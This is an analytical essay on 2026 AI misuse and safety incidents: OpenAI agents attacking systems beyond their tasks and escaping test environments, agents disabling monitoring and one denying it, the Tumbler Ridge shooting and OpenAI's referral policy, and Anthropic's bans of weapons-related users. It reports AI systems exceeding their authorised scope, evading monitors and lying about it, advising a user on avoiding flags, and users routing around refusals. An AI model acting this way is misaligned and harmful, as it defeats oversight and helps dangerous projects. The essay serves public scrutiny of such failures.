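Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could act in ways that no authority could against a crowd of people, because its agents all depended on computers it controlled. It began stopping the tests when it investigated the alert, and on 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July it had shut down the work it knew of that used the experimental model and its close relatives, and locked away their trained parameters. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. If 700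 people had carried out the attack, the police would have had to find them one by one. Anthropic needed ten days to map and ban the accounts of a single espionage group.

Even so, OpenAI initially missed another version from the same family, which it discovered and shut down on 29 July. It also could not recover everything, as one agent had copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

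In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. In September, another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents got out, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors (Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training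 on 1 October.

A provider can also withhold a model altogether. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. Withholding a model works only while others lack a comparable one, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July.

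All these measures depended on OpenAI's own judgement, and the company could have stopped the agents on 27 June as easily as on 20 July.

### Whether newer models are safer

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked systems outside their assignment during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software that customers' versions have could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. If this result holds up, the danger lies mostly in research settings, where providers deliberately remove safeguards and outsiders can see the least.

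The UK's AI Security Institute found that a newer model carried out unrequested attacks more often under similar conditions. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were switched off for Astra, so the result does not show how often customers' agents would do this. A more capable model also completes more of the attacks it starts, which may account for part of the gap, though a completed attack would do the same harm whatever the reason.

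The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents from early October in which agents weakened OpenAI's internal monitoring during routine programming work, and one agent then falsely denied it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its products' safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

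### Who has to be told

OpenAI apologised for its handling of the Medicare breach, and Kwon told the hearing that the company's response had not been good enough. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that whether to report them was up to the companies.

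In November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a government review into the breach, including mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and of misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend. The government also plans a regulator that can test models independently and impose significant penalties. It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. A duty to report would have shortened the 30 days that OpenAI took to send its email, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

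## Chats flagged months before a school shooting: Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach partly because it first had to discover the breach. By contrast, it noticed the violent conversations of a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, Canada, in June 2025, months before she killed eight people on 10 February 2026. It closed her account but did not tell the police.

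This was advisory use, so the harm took place entirely outside the provider's computers.

### What OpenAI did and what it disputes

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI said it refers a user to the police only if there is "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that it had concluded this account did not meet that threshold.

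The user soon moved to a second account. According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), she talked to ChatGPT between June 2025 and February 2026 about guns, homemade explosives, suicide and imagined mass shootings. On the day of the attack she shot her mother and brother at home, then drove to the local secondary school, where she killed five children, an education assistant and herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it heard about the shooting, but found the second account only after her name became public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not telling the police.

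Victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district have filed 41 lawsuits in California. *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (Weichel, 2026) reports that no court has tested the province's claims. Both sides accept that OpenAI banned the account, told nobody and missed the second account. They disagree about how and why the company made its decision.

| Point in dispute | The plaintiffs' claim | OpenAI's reply |
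|---|---|---|
| What staff advised | Reviewers judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police | The company considered a referral and found that the account did not meet its threshold |
| Who decided | Leaders overruled the reviewers, and the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer | Lehane had no part in the original decision, and the investigators do not report to him |
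| Why | To protect the company's reputation | To protect users' privacy and avoid distressing police visits |
| What the chats showed | She was planning an attack | None of her messages mentioned the school |

OpenAI's Jason Kwon made the denial about Lehane and also called it "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions do not prioritise safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports both statements, and neither includes a denial that reviewers wanted to call the police. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, supports the plaintiffs on that point. It reports that the user described gun violence over several days, and that employees saw a possible sign of real violence and argued for alerting the authorities. The claim therefore has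 some support outside the lawsuits, but the Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, so it still needs testing in court.

The content of the chats is also partly uncertain. Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* relays a claim by Mother Jones that OpenAI banned the first account because she had discussed attacking a well-known real shopping mall. If that is right, OpenAI's reviewers could see a possible target in June 2025, though not the one she attacked.

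According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the company's lawyers told the court in November that none of more than 10,000 messages named the school, and that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day afterwards. (The province counts more than 29,000 messages, perhaps because it includes ChatGPT's replies.) The fall in use is not very reassuring, because Mother Jones reports that in December, when she was writing only a few messages a day, she asked about making a part for a rifle.

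### Nothing to switch off

Anthropic could see GTG-1002's break-ins in its logs, and OpenAI could shut down the computers its agents were running on. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had only the user's conversations. It could not tell from them whether she owned a gun, whether she meant what she wrote, or what she did offline. It also could not have detected the shooting in its logs or stopped it with a command to its systems.

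According to Mother Jones, ChatGPT refused some of her requests about firearms and answered others, so a stricter version would have denied her some help. It is hard to say how much the answers helped her, because she may also have had help from a person. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a resident of Washington State, whom prosecutors accuse of giving her advice and money in the six months before the shooting. They allege that the two talked every day on the messaging platform Discord about weapons and possible targets. The accused has pleaded not guilty.

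ChatGPT may also have influenced her in ways that had little to do with technical information. Mother Jones reports that it affirmed her view of herself as sadistic and fixated on death. Violence prevention experts told the magazine that chatbots' humanlike engagement can fuel troubled people's planning for violence. Refusing to explain how guns work would not address this kind of influence.

The ban did not stop her from opening another account. It may have reduced what OpenAI knew about her, because her later conversations were in an account that the company had not linked to the first. She also now knew that someone was checking her chats. Mother Jones reports that she asked ChatGPT how to avoid another flag and that it advised her.

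OpenAI could still have told someone able to act outside its service. Planning allegedly took place on Discord, and CityNews found alarming activity on other websites. No single company had all of this information, but the police could have asked each one for its records. An RCMP spokesman told Global News that every company it approached after the shooting had complied.

The province's lawyers write that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". They are right to say only "could", because the attack came about eight months after the ban, and nobody knows whether officers would have visited her, found weapons or kept in touch for that long. Still, a call would have taken OpenAI very little effort, and it was the only measure available to the company that could have reached her at home.

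### Why most alarms are false

OpenAI could not send every automated flag to the police, because very few users are planning an attack. The following numbers are illustrative, not OpenAI's. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and one in a million is planning an attack. Suppose also that its classifier catches 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else.

| | Planning an attack | Not planning one |
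|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,200 | about 1.2 billion |
| Flagged | 1,188 | about 1.2 million |
| Not flagged | 12 | about 1.199 billion |

The share of flags that are correct is:

(share of planners × share of planners caught) ÷ (share of planners × share of planners caught + share of others × share of others flagged)

With these numbers, only about 1 flag in 1,000 points to a real planner, although the classifier is right about 99.9 per cent of users. Catching every planner would find only 12 more people, while reducing false alarms to a tenth would spare more than a million people from being wrongly flagged. If only one user in ten million were planning an attack, about 1 flag in 10,000 would be correct.

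The police would receive 1.2 million reports and could not look into most of them properly, so they might well miss the real threats. This is a problem even for the people who would accept 1,000 unnecessary police visits to prevent one mass shooting.

Human review makes it much more likely that a flagged account belongs to a real planner. If reviewers keep 90 per cent of the real planners and dismiss 99 per cent of the others, about 1,070 planners and 12,000 other people remain, or about 1 planner in every 12 accounts. Spending ten minutes on each flagged account would take about 100 full-time reviewers a year, which a large company can afford. The reviewers would also wrongly dismiss about 120 planners, so they need training and a way to revisit their decisions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that the company uses human review because automated systems can pick up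 signals of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance.

Repeated flags also help in principle. If a second flag were independent of the first and had the same error rates, about 1,176 planners and 1,200 other users would have two flags, so about half of those accounts would belong to planners. In practice the flags are not independent, because someone who quotes a violent film once will probably not trigger the classifier again, while a crime novelist will do so every week. Requiring a second flag therefore filters out one-off misreadings more reliably than it clears people with a lasting, innocent interest in violence.

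The provider also has to know that the flags concern the same person. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but it missed this one. *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the province's argument that the company held a name, email address, internet addresses and approximate location for both accounts. If OpenAI had linked the accounts, reviewers would have seen that a user banned over violence was now asking about guns.

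False alarms are a good reason not to forward every flag, but they do not explain the June 2025 decision. By then the account had passed the automated stage and staff had read the conversations. The number of cases was also small enough for the police to handle. Mint reports that OpenAI was referring about 15 to 30 cases a year, and that staff from several departments met in the summer of 2025 to discuss about ten cases and settle on criteria.

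Even among those few cases, the reviewers could not be sure who was dangerous. OpenAI had contacted law enforcement about a Tennessee student who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a Texas teenager who spent hours with ChatGPT imagining an attack on his own school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as employees know, he has not hurt anyone, but that does not show that the decision was right, because a conversation with the police or his parents might have been worthwhile even if he would never have attacked.

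### The argument about privacy

OpenAI argues for reporting users sparingly, partly because a report can harm the person reported. Officers may arrive without warning at the home of a young person who was only fantasising, which can distress the whole family. A report also gives private conversations to the state. In the 2025 meeting, according to Mint, the investigations team wanted to notify the authorities far more often, while the legal team argued that users should have more privacy, a view Altman had reportedly expressed inside the company.

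Reporting more chats to the police also carries risks. People tell chatbots about violent or suicidal thoughts that they would not tell a friend and will never act on. If they expect their words to reach the police, some will keep quiet and lose whatever help they might have found. Others may move to an open-weight model, which nobody monitors. OpenAI also has users in many countries, and a government that treats protest as violence could demand the same reports that Canada would like. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), by a law professor, concludes that Canada should seek greater openness from AI companies instead of more reports to the police.

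OpenAI is being sued both for reviewing users' chats and for not acting on what it read in them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users accuse the company of misleading them about privacy and letting outside firms review conversations without consent.

The case for reporting is that the harm is serious and little else can prevent it. A mistaken report can briefly frighten people, and occasionally do worse, but a missed one can cost lives. Staff had already read this user's conversations, so the remaining question was whether to share them with people who could check on her. OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the United States and the EU, including the version in force in June 2025, allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. Tom's Hardware points out that the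 policy left the decision to the company.

Referrals to law enforcement sometimes work. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report that cites the German newspaper Bild, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's system flagged the messages, an employee read them, and the company told the FBI. A court gave him eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her or owning guns. But he made direct threats against a particular person, so his case was much easier to judge than that of a teenager who talks about violence without saying what she will do.

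The privacy argument seems strong against sending automated flags to the police, but much weaker against reporting the few dozen accounts that alarm trained staff who have read the chats. If the plaintiffs are right about the reviewers, the Tumbler Ridge account was one of them.

### A lower threshold

Imminence was probably the wrong test for this kind of danger. OpenAI reviewed the account about eight months before the attack, so the company may have been literally right that the attack was not imminent. But a person collecting weapons can take months to prepare, and a provider that waits for a date or a place may never see one, because the user can discuss those details elsewhere or not at all.

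OpenAI has since changed its criteria for referring accounts. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that an account can now meet them even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. OpenAI no longer requires a user to name a target, so the fact that none of the messages named the school is a weaker defence of its original judgement.

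O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago". Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI adopted the new criteria before February 2026, it could have used them to review accounts it had already banned. O'Leary does not mention any such review. If OpenAI applied the lower threshold only to new flags, it would not have reconsidered this account.

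She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better referrals to local support for people in distress, regular checks on the automated system's thresholds, and stronger detection of banned users who return. The last promise is the most relevant to what went wrong after June 2025, but it is hard to keep. A banned user can return with a new email address and another internet connection, and stricter identity checks would reduce everyone else's privacy.

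Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises further changes that OpenAI announced in a post in October. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available elsewhere online. It will answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs, and OpenAI is working on applying the stricter limits to users it believes are under 18 even without such signs. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user fixates on violence.

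The limits on information about past attacks will inconvenience historians and journalists, and will keep little from anyone who can use a search engine. The limits that depend on a user's recent chats are better targeted, because they affect fewer innocent people. Ending a conversation may stop ChatGPT from reinforcing a fixation, but like the June ban, it does not by itself get help to the user or warn anyone around her.

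### Whether the changes work

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, a rate of over 800 a year. That is at least 27 times the 15 to 30 that Mint reports for the earlier period. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline of its own, and the Journal's figures may not count the same things. Even so, an increase this large suggests that OpenAI has lowered its threshold for referrals.

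OpenAI has not shown that the new threshold prevents violence. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many referrals led the police to a real danger, how many upset harmless people, how many banned users came back, and how many attackers used ChatGPT without triggering a flag. OpenAI has published none of these figures, though it plans to start regular safety reports in early 2027. Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because if police visit a teenager and no attack follows, nobody can be certain that one would have happened otherwise.

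OpenAI sends far more reports about child abuse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US national clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. This shows that a provider can run a large reporting system when it has clear rules and somebody is ready to receive the reports. It does not show that the company could report threats on the same scale, because an abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a violent conversation usually is not.

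Other companies have no common standard to follow. Brinsa, a consultant, reports in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that Anthropic told the police about two Claude conversations within six weeks and had published no threshold for doing so. Someone who makes the same threat to two companies' chatbots could therefore be reported to the police by one company and only banned by the other.

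OpenAI has resisted some of the outside scrutiny that could settle what happened in 2025. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered it to produce records about the user's interactions with ChatGPT. CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company asked a court to review the order. OpenAI also refused to give the province the chats and asked the California court to keep them sealed, citing the police investigation, a federal law on stored communications, and privacy.

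The judge rejected all three grounds on 3 December. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), she noted that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy. She ordered the parties to file the complaints publicly on 8 December, hiding only weapon-making instructions and one name, and to negotiate what to remove from the full chat logs. Outsiders should then be able to compare much of what OpenAI's reviewers read in June 2025 with the company's conclusion that the chats showed no credible and imminent planning.

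## Weapons-related researchers banned from Claude: what a ban takes back

After OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge user's account, she opened another. Besides cyber cases, Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons and six cases involving conventional weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these cases, but some of the scientists and engineers using them also came back, and others already had much of what they needed.

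### A blocked grant application

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily or escape the immune system. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which can cause severe pain for months. Altering an organism to give it a new or stronger property is called gain-of-function research. It can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated further, even though its classifier had blocked every exchange about the application.

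The investigation led to a platform that resold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developers knew that these customers disliked Claude's refusals, so they had it send a competitor's model any request that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks the platform relied on, and told other AI companies and government authorities what it had found.

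The operator was back within days and developing the platform again within weeks, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through it. The developer also expanded the system that sent biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this, apparently taking it for a way to reduce needless refusals.

The chikungunya research continued too, and Claude helped edit some of its results. Anthropic infers from these documents that the researchers had gone beyond a funding proposal. The classifier had stopped Claude from helping with the funding application, but the ban seems to have interrupted the platform for only a few days. Anthropic did at least recognise the operator's return, which OpenAI had failed to do with the Tumbler Ridge user, and it learned more about the platform from the new activity.

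### Whether the scientists meant harm

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in its five biology cases intended harm. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told the New York Times, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company chose caution because missing a malicious project could have severe consequences.

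The scientists may not know the purpose of their work either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

The other four cases are at least as hard to judge. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Another user had Claude draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox. The last two cases concerned toxins, and the researchers described their aims as largely medical, such as finding new painkillers.

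The orthopoxvirus application shows how easily people can read the same proposal in opposite ways. Anthropic says the researchers wanted to confirm that removing a gene weakens the virus, while Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes a plan to help the viruses evade immune defences. Anthropic explains that knowing what the gene does is equally useful for either purpose.

Some virologists think the company made too much of these cases. *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek report by Dnews, cites Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research, who thinks many of the experiments, perhaps all, are basic biology. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from these cases whether the research was linked to a weapons programme. He said that all the viruses and toxins involved are current public health threats,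 and that a military institute may study infections to protect its own troops, as the American military does.

All of the scientists had got around Anthropic's restrictions. Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, argues that conscientious researchers do not hide who they are. Koblentz agrees that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but he says it can also mean that scientists want the best tools available. Koblentz's reading seems fairer, because a scientist in a blocked country cannot use Claude without getting around the block. It is harder to explain one of the toxin cases that way, because the researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in progress reports to a national research programme.

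In both toxin cases, Anthropic banned the users for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, so it did not have to determine their intent. This makes banning users easier than referring them to the police, and a mistaken ban harms an innocent scientist much less than a mistaken accusation would.

### A weapons cell in Yemen

A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missile designs. Anthropic does not name the group, but The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026) places it in territory held by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls the Yemeni capital. Volz also thinks Anthropic is describing the Houthis.

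The group used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write the software that steers a missile and keeps it stable. It ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code, while the humans assigned the tasks. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but some got through because its members hid what they were building.

The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours they returned to Claude for help working out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. It found the activity through its own investigations, banned the accounts and shared information with governments and companies.

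By then the group had built an offline toolkit that simulates flights. It needs neither Claude nor the commercial programs that engineers usually buy for such work. The group can presumably use it to test changes to its software before the next launch, and Anthropic cannot switch it off.

### What a user still has after a ban

When a provider closes an account, the user may still have knowledge and skill, files and code, and access to other people's systems. A ban can't take these back, but it can deny the user any further work they may be relying on the AI to do.

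| What the user has | Example | What the ban does |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skill | A virologist has learned to plan a better study | Nothing |
| Files and code | The Yemeni group has its simulation toolkit | Nothing |
| Access to other people's systems | GTG-1002's agent created a user account inside a victim's network | Nothing, though the provider can warn the victim |
| Dependence on further AI work | The Yemeni group needs help to understand a failed test | Ends the help, unless the user finds another source |

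Agents tend to leave files behind. In another of the weapons cases, a small team of Russian freelancers used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Claude saved the code in the team's project files, and the team loaded some of it onto circuit boards. Anthropic could stop Claude from improving the software, but it had no way to delete the team's copy.

Users learn more from advice than from work an agent does for them. A scientist who has spent weeks discussing a research plan with Claude still knows the plan after a ban, and can probably also save the conversations. The two kinds of use overlap, since an agent's owner may study the code it writes and a user who asks for advice may only copy the answers.

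Some users prepare for losing access. A Chinese military researcher built targeting software with Claude and also connected the software to a model running on the researcher's own network. After the ban, the researcher could continue with that model, although it may have been less capable than Claude.

Large companies can go further and train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges of this kind between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. When Anthropic banned one set of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to another. A model trained this way keeps some of Claude's ability but not its safeguards, so its developer depends less on Claude with every exchange it collects.

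### How much work a ban removes

Suppose a harmful project needs 100 units of work and the provider bans the user after 40. If an agent did those 40 units and the user learned nothing, the user must find another way to do the remaining 60. If the user did the first 40 with advice, and learned enough to do half of the rest alone, the ban removes help with only 30.

The user may also find a substitute model. If the chance of this is one in two, and the substitute is as good as the original, the expected loss halves in both cases. The calculation is:

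Work removed = work remaining × share the user cannot do alone × chance of finding no substitute

| | No substitute | One-in-two chance of a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| An agent did the work | 60 | 30 |
| The user worked with advice | 30 | 15 |

The halved figures are averages over users who lose all the help they still needed and an equal number who lose almost nothing. The chikungunya platform's operator was in the second group, because the platform could already send requests to a competitor's model and regained access to Claude within days. For such users, the ban removes close to zero units and mainly delays them while they reconnect.

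On these numbers, a ban removes twice as much from a user who relied on an agent as from one who relied on advice. But the example assumes that both users have finished 40 units when the ban arrives, and agents usually work faster. If the agent had finished 80 units by the time the advised user finished 40, the ban would remove only 20 units from the agent's user, compared with 30 from the advised user. The agent's user ends up better off than the advised user if the agent has finished more than 70 units before the ban.

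The orthopoxvirus application took Claude about an hour. Anthropic could hardly have investigated and banned the account in that time, so only a refusal or an automatic halt could have prevented the work. The Russian drone project began in mid-May 2026 and ran longer, so a ban in the first week would have prevented far more of the work than a ban in August.

The example may also understate how much an agent's user loses, because code that nobody in the group understands is hard to repair. If half of the 40 finished units needed reworking, this user would have 80 units to replace instead of 60. The Yemeni group's quick return to Claude after the failed test suggests some dependence of this kind. But Anthropic says the groups building weapons already had hardware expertise, so they were probably better able than most to take over the software.

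### Whether users can use what they keep

One reply is that a ban takes back more than this, because knowledge fades and much of it is useless without practice. A person who read about a laboratory method in spring may have forgotten the important parts by autumn, and someone who remembers every word may still fail to carry it out. If the advised user in the example could do only a quarter of the remaining work alone, the ban would remove 45 units. If they could do none of it, the ban would remove 60, as it does for the agent's user.

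Forgetting seems to narrow the gap between the two users less than one might expect. A user who has saved the answers can reread them, and somebody who is actively working on a project will probably remember what it needs. Code also loses value over time, because someone has to adapt it when the hardware changes.

The point about practice is stronger. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, expects biologists to need physical laboratories to test their ideas for some time, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. He was explaining why the company had built its own laboratory, but the same limit applies to people trying to make a weapon. Many of them may be stopped by a lack of tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to put into words.

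The RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* disputes that this barrier is reliable. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive, and argues that language models can put into words much of what such projects need. The paper tested models from 2024, which are now far behind the best. But we can infer little from one man's success about how many others tried and failed, and growing a virus is a different task from making an explosive. Trials that put novices in a laboratory would give the best evidence on whether the barrier is reliable.

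Most of the people in Anthropic's report were not novices. The orthopoxvirus application described access to high-containment laboratories, the bird flu researcher's group probably had samples of the virus, and the Yemeni group had a rocket to launch. These users could put much of what they had learned into practice, so inexperience would not make up for the weakness of the ban.

Experts also need AI less. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, said he had seen nothing in Anthropic's biology cases that scientists could not have achieved without AI, though he thinks AI brings such methods within reach of more people. If he is right, scientists lose little from a ban because Claude added little to what they could already do. Novices might lose more, and they are also the least able to use the help they got before the ban.

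### Stricter refusals for stronger models

Because a ban leaves so much in place, what the model refuses to do at the start matters a great deal. In the example, a refusal before any work begins withholds all 100 units if the user has no other help.

Anthropic has tightened its refusals as its models have improved. In 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These protections were narrow and mostly concerned known weapons. Anthropic was less worried about experts, since its tests showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It says it can no longer be sure of this with its current models.

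Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detects such a question, the system passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). This annoyed many people who only wanted to understand a test result or revise for an exam. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced diverted questions by about 85 per cent in its tests. The system still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so professional biologists cannot use Fable 5 for much of their work. Some of that work looks dangerous but saves lives. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom.

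The bird flu case suggests that refusals can work even before a ban. The researcher used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because classifiers on its better models block this kind of research. Anthropic estimates that the two models mostly provided clerical help with tasks such as data analysis and study design. This is the company's own estimate, but it fits what the company knows about the models' abilities.

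Diverting a question to another model has limits, though. The questions that Fable 5 will not answer go to Opus 5, which also wrote the orthopoxvirus application. Opus 5's classifier did not block that work because the aim was to weaken the virus. The classifier also let through most of the work in the toxin cases. Anthropic intended this, because it had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new molecules.

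Anthropic concludes that no classifier can allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harm, because a classifier cannot reliably tell what an expert intends. It now wants to offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to people it has vetted. It runs a verification programme for life scientists, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* announces another, developed with the US government, for the advanced biology abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the misuse report before its release, also wants to limit access to trusted researchers.

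Vetting could cover much of what Koblentz says he would need to know to judge a project, such as a researcher's publications, institution and funding. It would also make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. It would not stop users from doing the same work with a competitor's model, as the chikungunya platform's customers could.

Anthropic has added classifiers that look for work on conventional weapons and powerful explosives. They may catch someone who asks for missile guidance software, but they will be less likely to catch someone like the Russian procurement manager in another case. This user asked Claude for price requests, supplier lists and tender documents, none of which looked unusual on its own.

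### What outsiders can check

After Anthropic published its report, one X user complained, "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified." Combs quotes the remark in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, alongside accusations that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their models are.

The complaint is largely fair for the biology cases. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot look up the publications and funding that Koblentz would want to see. Gounder points out that the company did not say which other model received the chikungunya requests or whether it answered them. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. It said most were ordinary civilian science but did not say how many were worrying.

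Anthropic has a good reason for the secrecy. It does not know that the scientists did anything wrong, and naming them could put them in danger. Before publication, it showed the report to outside experts, including Weber and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but reading the report would not have let them check the records behind it. Weber described the users as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which goes well beyond what Anthropic claims.

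Outsiders have a better chance of checking the weapons cases than a case involving a grant application, which leaves no physical evidence. Governments, UN panels and independent investigators have traditionally reconstructed weapons programmes from recovered hardware, and they may one day recover a Yemeni rocket whose software matches Anthropic's account.

Gounder notes that no American law required Anthropic to build the classifier that blocked the chikungunya request or to publish what it found. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company for doing both, but called it a serious problem that no US policy requires developers to test their models for biological risks. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, sees a problem with leaving such decisions to companies at all. In a news agency report carried by NDTV, he said companies are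 making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

Wain-Hobson quotes a researcher who worries that a company like Anthropic can decide that a line of research is dangerous and "just shut it down". The worry is reasonable for a scientist who depends on Claude and obeys its rules. But in the chikungunya case, the researchers continued their work with Claude's help after the ban.

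## A laboratory trial of AI advice for novices

Anthropic designed its biology classifier mainly to keep novices from obtaining known weapons. That is worthwhile only if AI advice helps a novice more than a search engine would. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question in a physical laboratory.

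### What the novices had to do

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A computer program randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could choose any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial roughly measures the help that a classifier would withhold.

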